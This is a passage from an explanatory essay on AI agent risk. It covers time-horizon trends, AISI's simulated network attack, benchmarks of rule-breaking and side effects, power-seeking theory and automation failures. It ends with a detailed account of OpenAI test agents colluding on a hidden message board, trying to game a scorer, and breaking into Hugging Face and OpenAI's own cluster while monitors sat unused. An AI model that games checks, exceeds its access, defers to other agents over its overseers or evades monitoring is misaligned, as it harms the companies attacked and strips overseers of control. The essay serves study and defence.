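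The growth rate of AI time horizons is better established than their length. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) recalculated the horizons to account for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans. The doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every variation, but a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. METR (2026) also reported in March that correcting one modelling mistake had lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20 per cent.

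The same proportional increase in human time doesn't always make tasks harder for AI by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that tasks that take humans 30 minutes are hardly more difficult for AI than tasks that take 2 minutes. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. A sudden jump on METR's chart may reflect a stretch of tasks that are about equally hard.

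METR's tasks are also tidier than most work, since each is self-contained and a computer can score the result. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* compares forecasts based on such tests with records of work inside AI companies. After an adjustment for unclear instructions and faulty tools, agents reached 80 per cent success only on real tasks about 9 minutes long at Google and 16 minutes long at OpenAI. Extrapolations from METR's tests gave task lengths 41 and 33 times as long. Many harmful projects would also be messy, which is somewhat reassuring. Breaking into computers is less messy than most, because an attacker can usually tell whether it worked.

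### Ord's constant failure rate

Toby Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed that an agent has the same chance of failing in each minute a human would need for the task. The chance of success is then pⁿ, with n counting minutes instead of steps, and the agent's 50% horizon is its half-life. Doubling a task's length squares the chance of success, so an agent that completes half of one-day tasks would complete a quarter of two-day tasks.

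Suppose a harmful project would take an expert 14 hours. Under the model, an agent with a 50% horizon of 3.5 hours would complete it about 6 per cent of the time, one with a horizon of 7 hours 25 per cent, and one with a horizon of 14 hours 50 per cent. If horizons double every four months, the chance of success rises from 6 to 50 per cent in eight months.

Ord's model also predicts the ratio between horizons at different success rates. The 80% horizon should be ln(0.8)/ln(0.5), or about 0.32, times the 50% horizon. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the measured horizons were 59 minutes at 50% and 15 minutes at 80%, a ratio of 0.25, which Ord considered close enough given the noise.

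Ord's model fits Claude Opus 4.5 much worse. On METR's original suite, Opus 4.5 had a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes, so Ord's model predicts an 80% horizon of about 93 minutes. METR measured 27 minutes. For tasks of that length, Ord's model predicts a failure rate of about 6 per cent, while METR's curve gives 20 per cent.

In OpenAI's figures on its own research, success also falls more slowly with task length than Ord's model predicts, so agents are worse than expected at short tasks and better at long ones. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* estimates that in October 2026 agents succeeded at 46 per cent of tasks that take people two to four hours. With the constant failure rate that Ord's model assumes, they would succeed at roughly 21 per cent of tasks twice as long, but the estimate was 35 per cent.

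In February 2026, Ord changed his mind and accepted, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, that agents become less likely to fail as they get further into a task. Gus Hamilton had fitted a curve with an extra parameter, k, which is 1 when the failure rate is constant and below 1 when it falls, and found that k was around 0.6 for most AI agents. Opus 4.5 still puzzled Ord because its k was similar to that of other agents. A k of 0.6 would put its 80% horizon at about 44 minutes, which is closer to the measured 27 minutes than the constant-rate estimate but still too long.

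The flatter curve has another explanation, which Ord mentioned in a footnote in 2025. Tasks of the same length may differ in difficulty, as the easy and hard networks did in the earlier example. The easy tasks then account for most of the successes on long tasks, and the combined curve flattens even if the failure rate within each task is constant. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proves that when β is below 1, METR's curve is compatible with a failure rate that stays constant, falls or even rises during a task. The two horizons of Opus 4.5 imply a β of about 0.6.

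Zhao used repeated runs to test how the failure rate changes within a task. If the rate is constant, an agent should succeed in two separate runs of a one-hour task as often as it succeeds in a single run of a two-hour task. If the rate falls during a task, double successes should be rarer than single successes on the longer task. In METR's data, double successes were more common than single successes on tasks twice as long for most of the leading models. This suggests that failure becomes more likely as a task goes on, or that difficulty grows faster than the time people need. The test assumes that runs of the same task are independent and that long tasks have the same spread of difficulty as short ones, which Zhao could not verify. On the newer suite, the result disappears when the analysis includes only tasks that METR timed people doing.

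So the misfit is evidence against a single failure rate for all tasks, but not good evidence that agents become more reliable as a long operation goes on. It also makes the 50% horizon a poor guide to dangers that depend on other success rates. A plan that allows only one attempt may need 99% reliability. Ord reports that Hamilton's curve and METR's fit the data about equally well, yet one gives a 99% horizon 20 times as long as the other.

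An attacker who can try many times needs much less reliability on each attempt. If the failure rate is constant, an agent has a 3.4% chance of completing tasks nearly 5 times as long as its 50% horizon. With a k of 0.6, it has the same chance on tasks about 14 times as long. An agent with a two-hour horizon might then occasionally complete a project that takes an expert more than a day.

### The 32-step simulated attack

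The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has a test that closely resembles the pⁿ calculation. The test, called The Last Ones, is a simulated attack on a corporate network in which an agent must chain 32 steps across many machines. AISI's researchers estimated that a human expert would need about 14 hours to complete it.

In runs with a fixed computing budget, the average number of steps completed rose from 1.7 for the August 2024 version of GPT-4o to 9.8 for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. If every step were equally hard and the first failure ended a run, these averages would imply success rates of about 63 and 91 per cent per step. At those rates, the chance of completing all 32 steps would rise from less than one in a million to about 5 per cent.

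In April 2026 AISI reported that Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the whole attack. GPT-5.5 was the second, succeeding in 2 of 10 attempts according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. That rate corresponds to a success rate of about 95 per cent on each step, though with only ten attempts anything from 89 to 98 per cent is plausible. At that point no model, including GPT-5.5, had completed AISI's other simulation, Cooling Tower, which is an attack on an industrial control system. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports that Mythos Preview had completed both simulations by AISI's next update in May.

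The blog post *AI "Watershed Moment" or expensive pen tester?* (2026) is sceptical about the April result, noting that Mythos Preview was roughly on the existing trend line on separate security challenges, which test one skill at a time. But the pⁿ calculation predicts this combination of steady improvement in separate skills and a first complete attack. The post also calculates that a human expert would do the same job more cheaply, quickly and reliably. That comparison matters to a company choosing whom to hire, but it is less reassuring about criminals who can't find an expert or an agent acting on its own.

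The 32 steps varied in difficulty. The best run by Opus 4.6 completed 22 of them, but those steps would have taken an expert only about 6 of the 14 hours. Raising the computing budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes, improved performance by up to 59 per cent, with no sign of levelling off. An attacker with more money can therefore get further with the same model. These were controlled tests, so they provide much more evidence about q, the chance that an attempt succeeds, than about d, the chance that someone at a real company notices and stops it.

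### Capability thresholds in safety rules

AI companies' safety rules have to specify when the company must act, even if the danger has no natural dividing line. Drink-driving laws similarly set a blood alcohol limit because the police need a number to enforce, although the risk of a crash rises steadily with the amount of alcohol in a driver's blood.

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework calls a capability "High" if it could amplify existing routes to severe harm and "Critical" if it could open up new ones. OpenAI committed to having safeguards in place before releasing a High model, and during development as well for a Critical one. Engineers can tell from such thresholds which safeguards to prepare. The thresholds also make it harder for a company to talk itself out of precautions when a release is close.

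It can be hard to tell whether a model has crossed a threshold. Anthropic's rules set one for "dramatic acceleration" of AI research by AI, which *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* describes as a doubling of the pace of progress. METR investigated the company for 11 weeks. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, it found that benchmark scores had been rising 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95 per cent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), and attributed most of the acceleration to AI.

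*AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* reports that Cotra, who works at METR, thinks Anthropic has already crossed its threshold. But the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano found that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration. Outsiders can't easily settle the matter because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, as METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses. In any case, a change from 1.9 to 2.1 could alter the company's obligations with little effect on the danger.

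A threshold for a model's capability also leaves out how people use the model. An agent with a 3.4 per cent chance of success per attempt might fall below the threshold, yet someone who ran it against 20 companies would have about an even chance of getting into at least one. Another model might fall far below the threshold because it lacks a single skill that a new tool could supply after testing.

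Companies can partly allow for this by testing models with good tools and generous budgets, and by setting their capability limit well below the level they fear. The faster a capability is growing, the larger that margin needs to be. If errors halve every four months, a company that finds a 3 per cent completion rate in one model should expect about 19 per cent from the next.

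## How can a narrow goal lead to serious harm?

Capability determines whether an agent can finish a harmful project, but harm can follow even when the operator asks for something ordinary, as most do. Suppose a company runs the software that several hospitals use to send prescriptions to their pharmacies. It puts an AI agent in charge of the servers and tells it to keep reported service failures at zero, a goal that covers one product and one metric.

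The agent could do harm by cheating to lower the number, or by damaging something the number doesn't measure. It could acquire access or avoid being switched off, because that helps keep the number down. It could also behave erratically, in a way that no goal explains.

### Cheating the measure

The company cares whether prescriptions arrive. It can't easily observe that from its own servers, so it counts failure reports, which a monitoring program files whenever a request takes longer than five seconds. The count is a good substitute as long as the only way to lower it is to fix faults. But the agent has permission to edit the monitoring program's settings. If it raises the limit from five seconds to an hour, the reports stop and the agent has met its objective, even though prescriptions still get stuck. Satisfying the literal measure of success while defeating its purpose is called specification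 gaming.

The company also uses the count to decide when to step in, so the cheating is more dangerous than the original fault. A technician would normally respond to a broken server within minutes, but if the monitor has been altered, the server may stay broken until a pharmacist calls about missing prescriptions.

*A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (2025) measured how often agents break ethical, legal or safety constraints to reach a performance target. Each scenario had two versions, one that ordered the agent to produce the outcome and one that only pressured it through a performance indicator. Comparing them helped the researchers distinguish obedience from violations the agent came up with itself. Across 12 models, violation rates ranged from 0.0 to 62.8 per cent, and most models were at or above 25 per cent. In some cases a model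 later classed its own actions as unethical, so ignorance of the rules doesn't explain those violations.

The experiment covers more than specification gaming, because an agent can break the law and still achieve what the target was meant to measure. However, at least one model broke no constraints under the same pressure, so a target doesn't make cheating inevitable.

### Damage to what the objective leaves out

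Now suppose the agent can't touch the monitor, so it has to keep the service running. When a disk fills up and the software is about to stop, the agent looks for something to delete. The largest folder holds the hospitals' records of past doses, which the software doesn't need in order to run, so the agent deletes it. The service stays up and the report of zero failures is true, but doctors have lost the records they use to check for overdoses. Those records had no value under the agent's objective, so it would delete them for any gain in reliability.

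A milder version of this happened in a test of AI agents on administrative tasks in Azure, Microsoft's cloud platform. *TheMCPCompany* (2025) reports that GPT-5 mistakenly and irreversibly deleted a virtual machine, a computer simulated in software.

*Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) measured such side effects more systematically. The researchers gave each of 11 models 201 office tasks involving email, calendars and support tickets, for a total of 2,211 runs. For each task they listed the changes that the user had authorised, and a program compared the list with every change the agent made. In one task, the user asks for a reply to a customer's email about an outage, and an agent that also comments on the internal ticket about the outage has made an unauthorised change.

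Agents made unauthorised changes in 15.2 per cent of runs, but this figure combines two kinds of task. In 45 tasks the request was ambiguous, and any change counted as a violation unless the agent asked for clarification first. Agents failed to ask in 38.8 per cent of these runs. In the other 156 tasks, 4.1 per cent of the runs that achieved the user's goal also included an unauthorised change. This 4.1 per cent is the closest figure to the dose records case, where the agent did its job but also caused damage. But the researchers counted unauthorised changes whether or not they did harm.

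Violations were about twice as common when a record was connected to others. The rate was 22.1 per cent for items in a series or thread and 21.0 per cent when related records were in several tools, compared with 9.4 per cent for isolated items. Hospital records are nearly always connected to others. Success rates were a poor guide to safety. DeepSeek V3.2 and GPT-5.4 both achieved the goal in about 88 per cent of runs, but DeepSeek V3.2 made unauthorised changes in 23.9 per cent and GPT-5.4 in 7.5 per cent.

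*VeriHarm-Bench* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2026) deliberately searched for side effects. The researchers had AI models make small, innocent changes to the wording of coding tasks until an agent both completed the task and caused damage. In one example, the user wants a script that appends one file to another only once, even if the script is rerun. The agent achieves this by emptying the source file. The researchers then gave the 150 examples with the highest quality scores to four stronger agents, which completed 95.1 per cent of the tasks on average. In 58.2 per cent of all cases, the agents both completed the task and caused the damage.

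That 58.2 per cent figure can't be applied to ordinary work, because a weaker agent had already made such a mistake on every task. But it suggests that agents don't automatically stop making these mistakes as they improve.

### Access and continued operation as means to an end

An agent with a short task can still have a reason to seek more access than it was given. Suppose the company runs its agent for a single night. At one o'clock, prescriptions start to fail because of a fault in a hospital database that the agent has no permission to change. A technician could fix the fault in half an hour, but the agent could fix it in a minute by using an administrator's password that somebody left in a configuration file. If the agent plans ahead and compares these options by their effect on the count, it will use the password. Access has become an instrumental goal, which means the agent seeks it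 because it helps achieve another goal.

A routine update is due to shut the agent down for twenty minutes at three o'clock. Any failures during the shutdown would count against its target, so postponing the update would also help it meet the target. The agent doesn't need a lasting drive to survive for any of this to happen, because it all follows from a target that expires in the morning.

Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, uses "power" to mean roughly whatever helps many kinds of agent pursue many kinds of objective. If he is right that power is so widely useful, even a trivial objective can give an agent a reason to get more of it. The password may do no damage that night. But until someone revokes it, any later mistake by the agent can affect the hospital's database, and anyone who hijacks the agent can get into it. OpenAI's agents took a similar route when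 they broke into Hugging Face.

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, asked several models a set of AI safety questions, generally repeating each question at least 30 times. When asked about being disconnected, Claude Sonnet 4 answered differently in nearly every run. This is some evidence against a settled aversion to being switched off, since a model with a firm drive to keep running would presumably have been more consistent. But the question didn't involve a task that shutdown would interrupt, so the result is weak evidence about an agent that has a target to meet.

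### Erratic behaviour with no stable goal

The agent might also fail in ways that serve no goal. For example, it might restart a faulty server on Monday, then treat the alarm for an identical fault on Tuesday as a drill. On Wednesday it might start moving prescriptions to a spare machine, lose track, and leave half of them behind. Patients could miss their medicine on Tuesday and Wednesday nights.

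Hägele and colleagues wanted to know whether AI failures look more like this or more like the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. They ran the same task many times and split the error into two parts:

Error = Bias² + Variance

Bias is the gap between the correct result and the model's average result. Variance is how widely the results of separate runs scatter around that average. A model that makes the same mistake every time has high bias, while one that makes a different mistake each time has high variance. The researchers call variance's share of the total error "incoherence".

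In the coding tasks, an automated test gives 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail. If an agent passes a test in a fraction s of its runs, its error on that test is 1 − s, its squared bias is (1 − s)² and its variance is s(1 − s). Three cases show how the measure behaves:

| Runs that fail the test | Error | Bias² | Variance | Incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0% |
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 50% |
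| 10% | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 90% |

The agent that hardly ever fails has the highest incoherence, so a high value doesn't mean a model is unreliable. Incoherence describes the pattern of a model's errors.

The team tested Claude Sonnet 4, two of OpenAI's smaller reasoning models and the Qwen3 family on science questions, coding tasks and questions about AI safety. In every setting, the models were more incoherent when they reasoned longer or took more actions. Longer tasks tend to be harder, so the researchers split runs of the same task at the median length and compared the two halves. The longer runs were more incoherent, although both halves were about equally accurate.

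The results for model size were mixed. As Qwen3 models grew, their errors became more coherent on easy questions and less coherent on the hardest ones, though the second trend was noisy. In an artificial task, small purpose-built models learned to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical function. As these models grew, their bias fell faster than their variance, as if they learned the goal before they learned to pursue it reliably. Hägele and colleagues expect future failures to resemble industrial accidents more than the consistent pursuit of a wrong goal.

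### Criticism of the Hot Mess paper

The blogger RobertM argues in *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* that the paper's measure of incoherence has little to do with the ordinary meaning of the word. A model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001 would count as extremely incoherent, even though it would almost never make a mistake. He sees no reason to think that such a model couldn't pursue goals against people's interests. The paper's team agreed that the name was confusing and now calls the measure "error-incoherence". Jascha Sohl-Dickstein, a co-author, conceded that parts of the accompanying blog post were sloppy but defended the paper. He thinks a model with those numbers would be less worrying, because any wrong goal it pursued would change from run to run.

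They also disagree about whether larger models are more incoherent. RobertM says that in most of the experiments, larger models were as coherent as smaller ones or more so. Sohl-Dickstein replies that incoherence clearly rose with intelligence in two of three settings. But one of those settings is the artificial task, and the other is a survey in which people ranked AI models, animals, famous humans and organisations by intelligence and coherence. Neither is good evidence about the language models that companies use. Some of the rise on hard questions could also come from how incoherence is calculated, since on a single pass-or-fail test it goes up whenever the model gets better at the test.

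The finding that incoherence rises with task length is more robust, because on a pass-or-fail test the lower success rates on longer tasks would by themselves reduce incoherence. *Another short critique of the anthropic hot mess paper* suggests a different explanation, that a long chain of reasoning can make more of the possible answers look plausible than a short one can. The scatter would then come from the questions and not from the models. This distinction matters for theories of how models work, but a hospital would face scattered errors on long tasks either way.

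Averaging is a common remedy for scattered errors. When the researchers averaged a model's answers to the same question, variance fell in proportion to the number of answers, but bias stayed the same. Averaging works for exam questions, but not for actions like restarting a hospital's server, because the effects of repeated attempts can't be averaged.

The paper provides little evidence about cheating because its tasks had clear correct answers and, in the researchers' view, no badly chosen measure of success. The prescription company, however, chose a bad measure. Hägele and colleagues worry that errors from badly chosen objectives will dominate as models get better at everything else.

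### Carlsmith's conditions for dangerous power-seeking

Erratic errors can kill people, but they don't build on one another, and a malfunctioning agent doesn't work against a technician trying to switch it off. Carlsmith thinks this separates accidents from existential catastrophe. Nuclear contamination is hard to clean up, but it isn't trying to spread. A system that doesn't seek power can do only as much harm as its existing power allows, and it won't resist correction, so he finds it hard to see how people would fail to contain it.

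He focuses on AI systems with three properties:

- *Advanced capability*: the system outperforms the best humans at some tasks that bring significant power in today's world, such as hacking, persuasion, scientific research or military strategy.
- *Agentic planning*: it makes and carries out plans in pursuit of objectives, using a model of the world.
- *Strategic awareness*: its model represents, with reasonable accuracy, what would follow from gaining or keeping power over people and the world.

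Partially capable systems can have all three properties in Carlsmith's argument: advanced capability, agentic planning and strategic awareness. Carlsmith doesn't require human-level ability at everything or assume that the objective is long-term. He accepts that strategic awareness comes in degrees. The Go program AlphaGo plans but has none, because it models only the game, while an agent that takes account of passwords and scheduled shutdowns has some. In 2021 Carlsmith estimated a 5 per cent chance of an existential catastrophe by 2070 from systems with these properties, though he called the estimate highly unstable. A year later he raised it to more than 10 per cent.

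However, the AI doesn't need to have all three properties itself. A system that can break into almost any network but makes no plans of its own is still dangerous if an intelligence agency directs it. The agency's staff choose the targets and judge when to hide, and the system carries out the attacks. Stuxnet, the computer worm that sabotaged Iranian nuclear centrifuges, didn't need strategic awareness because the people behind it supplied the strategy. If advanced capability arrives years before reliable planning, a catastrophe of this kind could come sooner than one caused by an AI acting alone.

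The people and the AI together have all three properties, so Carlsmith's conditions still hold. But the precautions differ, because people who direct an AI have to communicate and move money, which leaves evidence for investigators, and each person can supervise only a limited number of systems. The argument also concerns misuse, so it gives no reason to think that the prescription agent would cause a catastrophe if nobody directed it to.

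### Reaching an objective without maximising it

It is also doubtful that every system with an objective will seek power. The worry is strongest for a maximiser, a system that takes any available step that makes its objective more likely, however small the gain. But a system can reliably bring about an outcome without taking every such step. Carlsmith mentions the researcher Katja Grace's example of a fire, which tends towards one kind of outcome without planning.

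Software can be similar. The prescription company could replace its agent with several thousand fixed rules, such as restarting any server that stops responding and alerting a technician when a disk is nearly full. In familiar conditions, the rules would keep failures close to zero. The system would never steal a password, because it wouldn't search for new ways to reduce failures.

Many systems could fall between a list of rules and a maximiser, and companies have reasons to want both predictability and initiative. Fixed rules fail in situations nobody foresaw, which is when companies most need help. The argument is therefore good evidence that useful systems don't have to be maximisers. It is less reassuring about agents that developers train specifically to find solutions nobody has thought of.

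Drexler (2019), in *Reframing Superintelligence*, argues that the task can limit the risk. A program that translates a sentence has no goal beyond translating it, so acquiring more computers or protecting itself from shutdown would only waste resources. He expects risk to fall when the objective is limited in space, time and scope, and when the scoring penalises resource use and unintended effects. Under those conditions, improving the system should make it safer, because it would waste less.

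Drexler also repeats a remark from about 1990 by the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky that a machine whose only goal is to play the best possible game of chess could pursue that goal by turning everything within reach into chess-playing machinery. Chess is a narrow subject, but the goal of playing the best possible game includes no stopping point and no penalty for using up resources. This is compatible with Drexler's argument, since the chess machine lacks the limits he recommends.

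The leading AI products of 2026 are general models that can translate, plan routes and find security flaws. Drexler expected instead that pressure to cut costs would strip systems of abilities their task didn't need, so that an efficient translation program would never plan a vehicle's route. His point about goals still holds, because he also argued that a system with broad knowledge can have a limited task. But when a company gives a limited task to a general model, the model already has the skills to take a harmful shortcut.

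### Would a system able to destroy humanity still be narrow?

Some people accept that narrow goals can cause harm but deny that a narrow system could destroy humanity, because it would have to overcome governments, armies and scattered survivors, which takes competence in many fields. One could reply that mastery of one field, such as nanotechnology, might be enough. But then the disaster might be better described as a case of technology going wrong with some help from AI.

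The objection is fairly convincing about extinction, but it concerns the system's skills, not its goal. It also doesn't rule out smaller harms, since an agent that couldn't defeat an army could still lose prescriptions, delete medical records or black out a city. And it doesn't apply when people supply the missing skills, as they could for the drug-design system that proposed chemical weapons.

### Which limits reduce the harm

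A goal can be narrow in subject but have no other limits. The prescription agent's objective concerns one number at one company, but it has no end date or budget, and the agent can always do a little more to make a failure less likely. A narrow subject restricts which results count as success but not how the agent pursues them, so it does little to prevent the harms described above.

A time limit helps more because it weakens an agent's motive for self-preservation. An agent whose task ends at six in the morning gains nothing from a plan that would take until next month to work. But quick, irreversible damage remains as likely as before, since an agent can edit a monitor or delete a folder in seconds and make use of a stolen password within the hour.

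The company could also choose a less demanding target, such as a working service 99.9 per cent of the time, which allows about 43 minutes of failure in a 30-day month. The agent could then wait half an hour for the technician and still meet its target. Penalties for side effects, as Drexler proposes, would also help, but only with side effects that somebody has thought of. If the company had thought of the dose records, it would probably have protected them anyway.

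Limits on access reduce harm the most, provided they don't depend on the agent's compliance. In *Task Success Is Not Enough*, every agent was instructed to ask for clarification when a request was ambiguous, but agents often went ahead anyway. A technical barrier is more dependable. If the agent's account can't edit the monitor, read the password file or delete the dose records, the attempt fails whether it came from cheating, planning or confusion.

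Records of real failures support this. *What Breaks When LLMs Code?* (2026), a study of reported failures by AI coding assistants, found that the vast majority of severe incidents came from tasks in which the assistant changed something, while tasks that only involved reading were comparatively safe. Of the reported failures in set-up and configuration work, 68.4 per cent caused high or critical damage. People probably report serious failures more often than trivial ones, so that percentage is likely to be too high for failures in general. This reporting bias less easily explains the difference between tasks that change something and tasks that only involve reading.

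An agent with read-only access can't restart a server, so the company would lose some of the benefit of using one. It could instead let the agent restart servers freely but require a technician's approval for deletions and new permissions. This works only if the technician reads the requests carefully and the agent, which may be better than the company's staff at finding security flaws, can't bypass the approval step.

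## What harm have narrow automated systems already done?

Automated systems with narrow objectives have already killed hundreds of people, and one cost a stockbroker more than $460 million in under an hour. These systems were ordinary software that followed fixed rules, built years before capable AI agents existed. The known break-ins by AI agents in 2026 did much less damage, but the agents reached real companies' computers that nobody had asked them to attack.

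### Knight Capital's trading software

Knight Capital was an American broker that handled about a tenth of all trading in listed US shares. Its order router, SMARS, split each customer's order into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges until it had bought or sold the right number of shares. On 1 August 2012, one of the router's eight servers kept sending orders after it had reached that number.

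The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) regulates American share trading. Its *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) traces the fault to a feature called Power Peg, which Knight stopped using in 2003 but left on its servers. In 2005 Knight moved the function that counted completed trades, so Power Peg could no longer detect when an order was complete, and Knight did not retest Power Peg after the change. In 2012 Knight wrote new software that reused the setting that had once switched Power Peg on. A technician copied the software to seven servers but missed the eighth, where the setting still switched on Power Peg.

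The router turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades in about 45 minutes, or roughly 1,500 a second. Knight was left with about $3.5 billion of shares it hadn't meant to buy, and had sold another $3.15 billion it hadn't meant to sell. It eventually lost about $10 million for every minute the fault lasted. The fault also affected other traders. In 37 stocks, the price moved by over 10 per cent while Knight's trades made up more than half of the volume.

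Knight's staff had several chances to prevent this. About an hour and a half before the market opened, an internal system began sending emails that identified the error. It sent 97, but they weren't designed as alerts, and staff generally didn't read such messages. When trading began, senior staff saw the unwanted shares piling up, but their monitoring screen didn't show the limits that applied, lagged when trading was heavy, and couldn't stop orders. The account where the shares accumulated had a $2 million limit, but Knight hadn't connected that limit to anything that could enforce it.

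The technicians then made things worse by removing the new software, which they suspected was at fault, from the seven servers that were working properly. Those servers began running Power Peg as well. The SEC concluded that a second technician checking the installation could have averted the event. Knight settled the case without admitting or denying the findings. Knight had plenty of people maintaining the router, but they had to diagnose the fault while the router kept trading.

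### The Boeing 737 MAX

The Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), a flight-control function on the Boeing 737 MAX, did far worse harm. Its objective was to make the aircraft handle like earlier 737s when the nose was too high relative to the oncoming air, and it did this by moving part of the tail to bring the nose down. The aircraft had two sensors that measured this angle, but MCAS used only one of them on each flight.

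On 29 October 2018, that sensor read about 21 degrees too high on a Lion Air flight from Jakarta. MCAS pushed the nose down repeatedly. Each push could last nearly ten seconds, and MCAS could push again five seconds after the pilots corrected it. The aircraft hit the sea within 12 minutes of take-off, killing all 189 people on board. On 10 March 2019, another false sensor reading set off MCAS on an Ethiopian Airlines flight, which crashed six minutes after take-off and killed 157 people.

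Indonesia's National Transportation Safety Committee found in its 2019 final report on the first crash that mechanics had fitted the faulty sensor the day before. The investigators couldn't establish that anyone had tested it properly afterwards. The fault had also appeared on the flight before the crash. That crew cut the power to the motor that moves the tail and landed safely, but left important details out of their written report, so the engineers who checked the aircraft overnight didn't find the cause.

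The next crew didn't know about MCAS, because Boeing had left it out of the pilots' manuals. A US House of Representatives committee reported in 2020 that Boeing had assumed pilots would react within four seconds. In a simulator in 2012, a Boeing test pilot had taken more than ten seconds and judged the result catastrophic. Boeing had issued instructions for this failure before the Ethiopian flight. The Ethiopian crew cut the power to the tail motor, but by then the aircraft was going too fast for them to move the tail by hand. Regulators grounded the 737 MAX worldwide within days of the second crash.

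MCAS undid the pilots' corrections because the sensor reading that triggered it hadn't changed, even though it had no representation of the pilots and no aim of defeating them. This slightly complicates Carlsmith's argument in the previous section that a malfunctioning system, unlike one that seeks power, doesn't resist correction.

### The intrusion into Hugging Face

Hugging Face runs a platform where people share AI models and data. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing its models on ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks that each require an agent to exploit a software flaw and retrieve a hidden piece of data called a flag. OpenAI had reduced the usual safeguards to measure the models' full ability. The test's creators had unintentionally included some impossible tasks, in which nobody could exploit the flaw. OpenAI counted 198 tasks that none of its models had ever solved.

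OpenAI meant the agents to work separately and without internet access. On 8 July, an agent stuck on an impossible task left a request for help in an internal software store that all of them used, and other agents found it. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), roughly 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files there by 13 July. OpenAI found that 93 per cent of the tasks they discussed were among the 198 that no model had solved.

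Within hours, the agents had worked out how to produce the correct flag for any task without solving it. OpenAI's scorer would have accepted these flags. But the agents had read the paper describing ExploitGym and inferred that the scorer would also check how they had obtained the flag. Hundreds of them therefore spent days trying to game a check that OpenAI's version of the test didn't include.

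The agents targeted Hugging Face because they expected to find records there of other attempts at the test, which might reveal how the scorer worked. METR concluded that this seemed to be their main motive, ahead of stealing answers. OpenAI emphasizes the search for solutions more, but it also reports that most of the agents already had the correct flag, which supports METR's reading. The agents' scores did not improve as a result of any of this.

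On 10 July an agent found Hugging Face users' login credentials exposed on the internet and posted them on the board. By the following afternoon agents were running commands on the company's servers, and about 700 agents took part in the attack. METR looked at 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack began, and more than 90 per cent joined in. In their written reasoning, the agents often described the attack as unethical or outside their task, but they joined partly because they expected the board's research into cheating to be useful and partly because they generally tended to help other agents.

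One agent paused because it had no permission to attack a real company. Another agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first treated this as authorisation. Other agents refused to take part, and a few took destructive action to stop the transfer of private data. Most of the tens of thousands of agents OpenAI had launched in the test never used the board, so the collective was a small minority.

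The incident did limited damage to Hugging Face. OpenAI's technical report states that agents ran code on 41 production servers, gained full control of at least one, obtained credentials and a limited amount of internal data, and downloaded four private code repositories. They also misused a user's account at another company and broke into a customer's application on Modal, a cloud provider. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports no evidence of tampering with the company's public models and data. The company had to rebuild the affected servers and replace credentials.

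The agents were strong at finding previously unknown software flaws, and they divided the work among themselves without human direction. They were much weaker at judging whether any of it was worth doing. As far as the published accounts show, they didn't test their belief about the scorer by submitting a flag, and many feared that a failed attempt would disqualify them. Some interfered with one another's work or crashed their own runs in experiments for the group.

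### How people discovered the intrusion and ended it

Hugging Face was the first to notice the intrusion, using AI-assisted monitoring, and cut off access on 13 July. The attack was already much weaker by then because many agents' runs, including those of every central coordinator that METR identified, had ended around the start of 12 July. METR doesn't know why they ended. When Hugging Face disclosed the incident on 16 July, it knew that AI agents had carried out the attack but not whose they were.

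The company's investigators first tried to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events with commercial AI models, but the models' safety filters blocked the requests because they couldn't distinguish a defender studying an attack from someone planning one. The company instead used GLM-5.2, a model with published weights that it could run on its own machines.

Meanwhile, the agents had turned back to OpenAI's own network, where they gained administrator access to a research cluster on 19 July. An alert that day led OpenAI's staff to investigate. On 20 July they found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files, and Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of them after the attack. OpenAI stopped the tests and began removing the agents' access, including 22 administrator accounts the models had created. By 23 July OpenAI reported that it had shut down all work involving the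 main model's family, but it found and shut down one more version on 29 July.

OpenAI could have acted much earlier, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). Agents were already leaving each other messages during training in May, and late that month an internal team saw some of this activity and some forbidden internet access. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert, which responders traced to agents using the software store as a message board, but the on-call staff advised that the test didn't need to be stopped.

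A week later, heavy traffic from the agents knocked the software store offline. OpenAI removed the exposed credentials, blocked the weaknesses it knew about and resumed testing on 7 July. The agents had a new message board a day later. The leaders handling the outage hadn't understood that the agents were communicating, so they had treated the problem as a security fault in one piece of software.

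OpenAI also had monitors that read models' written reasoning, but it hadn't switched them on for these tests. It estimates that the monitoring system it had by late August would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach. In a later experiment, the models' tendency to break into infrastructure fell more than a hundredfold when OpenAI ran them with the instructions and software used for the public version of ChatGPT. Both results come from the company's own tests after the event, when it knew what to look for.

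### Break-ins during other AI tests

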